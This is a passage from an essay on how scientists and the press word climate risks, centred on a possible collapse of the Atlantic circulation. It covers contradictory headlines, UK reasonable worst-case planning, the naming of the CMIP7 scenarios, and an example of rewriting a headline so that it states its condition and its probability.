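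*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June workshop of 61 experts. The experts broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, and that 20 years of measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural swings. They disagreed about whether realistic warming can push the circulation past a tipping point.

#### The headlines

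The Guardian headlined the first 2025 study *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century, study finds* (Carrington, 2025). Six months later, it reported from a second study that a collapse was "no longer low-likelihood", a description that one of the second study's co-authors endorsed on RealClimate. Both reports can be true, because the first concerns a completed collapse before 2100 and the second concerns a shutdown after 2100 that may become unavoidable decades earlier. But the second headline gives no date, so readers could think that scientists had changed their minds about this century.

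Coverage of Portmann's study went further. *Critical Atlantic current significantly more likely to collapse than thought*, an email by Pam (2026), preserves the Guardian's headline and opening, which present a finding about weakening as one about collapse. The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now ‘almost inevitable’* (2026) bases its claim on a projected slowdown of 42 to 58%. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute, said that he once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and that it now looked like more than 50%. His remark, as quoted in *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, includes neither a date nor an emissions pathway, so nobody could check it later.

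In June 2026, *shifting currents* (Voosen, 2026) reported new data suggesting that the circulation may withstand warming better than scientists had feared. In August, BBC Science Focus published *A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse* (Kalvelage, 2026). Within 18 months, someone who read only the headlines would have seen the collapse described as unlikely, then almost inevitable, then less likely than feared, and then certain.

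### Reasonable worst cases

Governments plan for emergencies with what Britain calls a "reasonable worst-case scenario". For each hazard in the National Risk Register, officials describe the worst plausible version, leaving out highly unlikely variations. Hospitals and fire services use this description to decide how many beds or pumps they might need. Officials rate the scenario's likelihood separately, so the description doesn't also have to be a forecast.

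Labelling a scenario as a worst case works only if the label stays with it. In August 2019 the *Sunday Times* published leaked British plans for leaving the European Union without a deal, which warned of shortages of fresh food and medicines. The newspaper said its copy was headed "base scenario". The version that the government released in September was almost the same but was headed "reasonable worst case". Under the first heading, readers would take the shortages as what the government expected, rather than as a possibility to prepare for.

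Risk registers also suit sudden emergencies better than slow ones. The British register generally rates accidents and natural hazards by their chance of happening in the next five years. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening over 75 years, spread evenly, has only about a 0.3% chance in any five-year period. A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation has almost no chance of happening in the next five years, even if emissions in those years help to cause it later.

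Planners need longer scenarios for such risks, and the UK Climate Resilience Programme's *High impact scenarios and storylines* was meant to provide some, including extremes of cold, drought and sea-level rise. Governments differ in how far they act on such scenarios. Iceland designated the potential collapse of the Atlantic's system of currents a national security concern in 2025, whereas a British minister said in 2024 that the government had not assessed the effects of such a collapse.

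People can disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" worst case. Officials who rule out too much will be unprepared, while ruling out too little may lead them to spend money on defences that other services needed more. Planners should therefore state what a scenario leaves out.

### "High" and "Medium"

The plain names of the CMIP7 scenarios prevent at least one error, since nobody can mistake "High" for 8.5 °C. Codes also cause other errors. In its report on Portmann's study, the Greek newspaper To Vima described SSP2-4.5 as "the average of CMIP6 climate models", although it is a single emissions pathway that many models have run.

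"Medium" may well encourage the same mistake, because it sounds like the middle of a range of estimates, and so like the best guess. Van Vuuren and colleagues based the scenario on current policies and gave it no probability. Readers may also take "medium" to mean moderate harm, although the scenario's median warming is 2.9 °C.

"High", by contrast, sounds like an ordinary step up from Medium, although the designers pushed the scenario to the edge of what they considered plausible. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, describes it as a way to explore what happens "if everything goes wrong". That is much clearer but still slightly inaccurate, because the scenario fixes only emissions and not the climate's response. The set also has a "Very Low" but no "Very High", so some readers may suspect that scientists have hidden the real worst case.

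Readers would be less likely to misread the scenario names if each included a short description, such as "High (climate policy rolled back)" and "Medium (2025 policies frozen)". Researchers could test both versions on readers, as Budescu did with the likelihood words, before thousands of papers adopt the short names.

### Whether careful wording hides the danger

Some scientists worry that this caution makes a real danger sound remote. Shepherd (2019) argues in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* that climate scientists focus on avoiding false alarms and so risk failing to give warnings that are needed. If researchers stay silent until they are confident, the public may not hear about a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening.

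Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people played a computer game about a landslide. Players told that the landslide was "unlikely" were less willing to evacuate than those told there was "a small probability" of it, though the risk was the same.

That is a good argument against vague and negative wording, but it doesn't justify leaving out the probability. "A 5% chance that farming fails across much of Britain" is both careful and alarming. Rahmstorf says he already considered the risk of an Atlantic shutdown too high when he put it at 5%, so his case for cutting emissions never depended on a shutdown being likely. Overstatement also reduces trust, as the twelve-year deadline did.

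Worst cases such as global societal collapse are harder to state because they have no defensible probability. A writer can describe the consequences and say plainly that nobody knows how likely they are. Calling collapse "unlikely" or "inevitable" would claim knowledge that nobody has.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented headline:

> Maize harvests to collapse by 2100, scientists warn

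It gives a date and a vague consequence, but no condition or probability. The maize estimate that Kemp and colleagues cite, an 86% chance of a large loss each year, applies at 4 °C of warming, which probably has a 3 to 6% chance of happening by 2100. A better headline would be:

> If the world warms by 4 °C by 2100, a 3–6% chance, top maize regions would lose over a tenth of their crop in most years

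That is long, and an editor might move the percentages to the line below. The article should add that the yearly chance of such a loss is already 7% at 2 °C, so readers don't think lower warming is safe. The newspaper has to update only the 3–6% if governments tighten climate policy, and only the crop loss if breeders develop maize that tolerates more heat.
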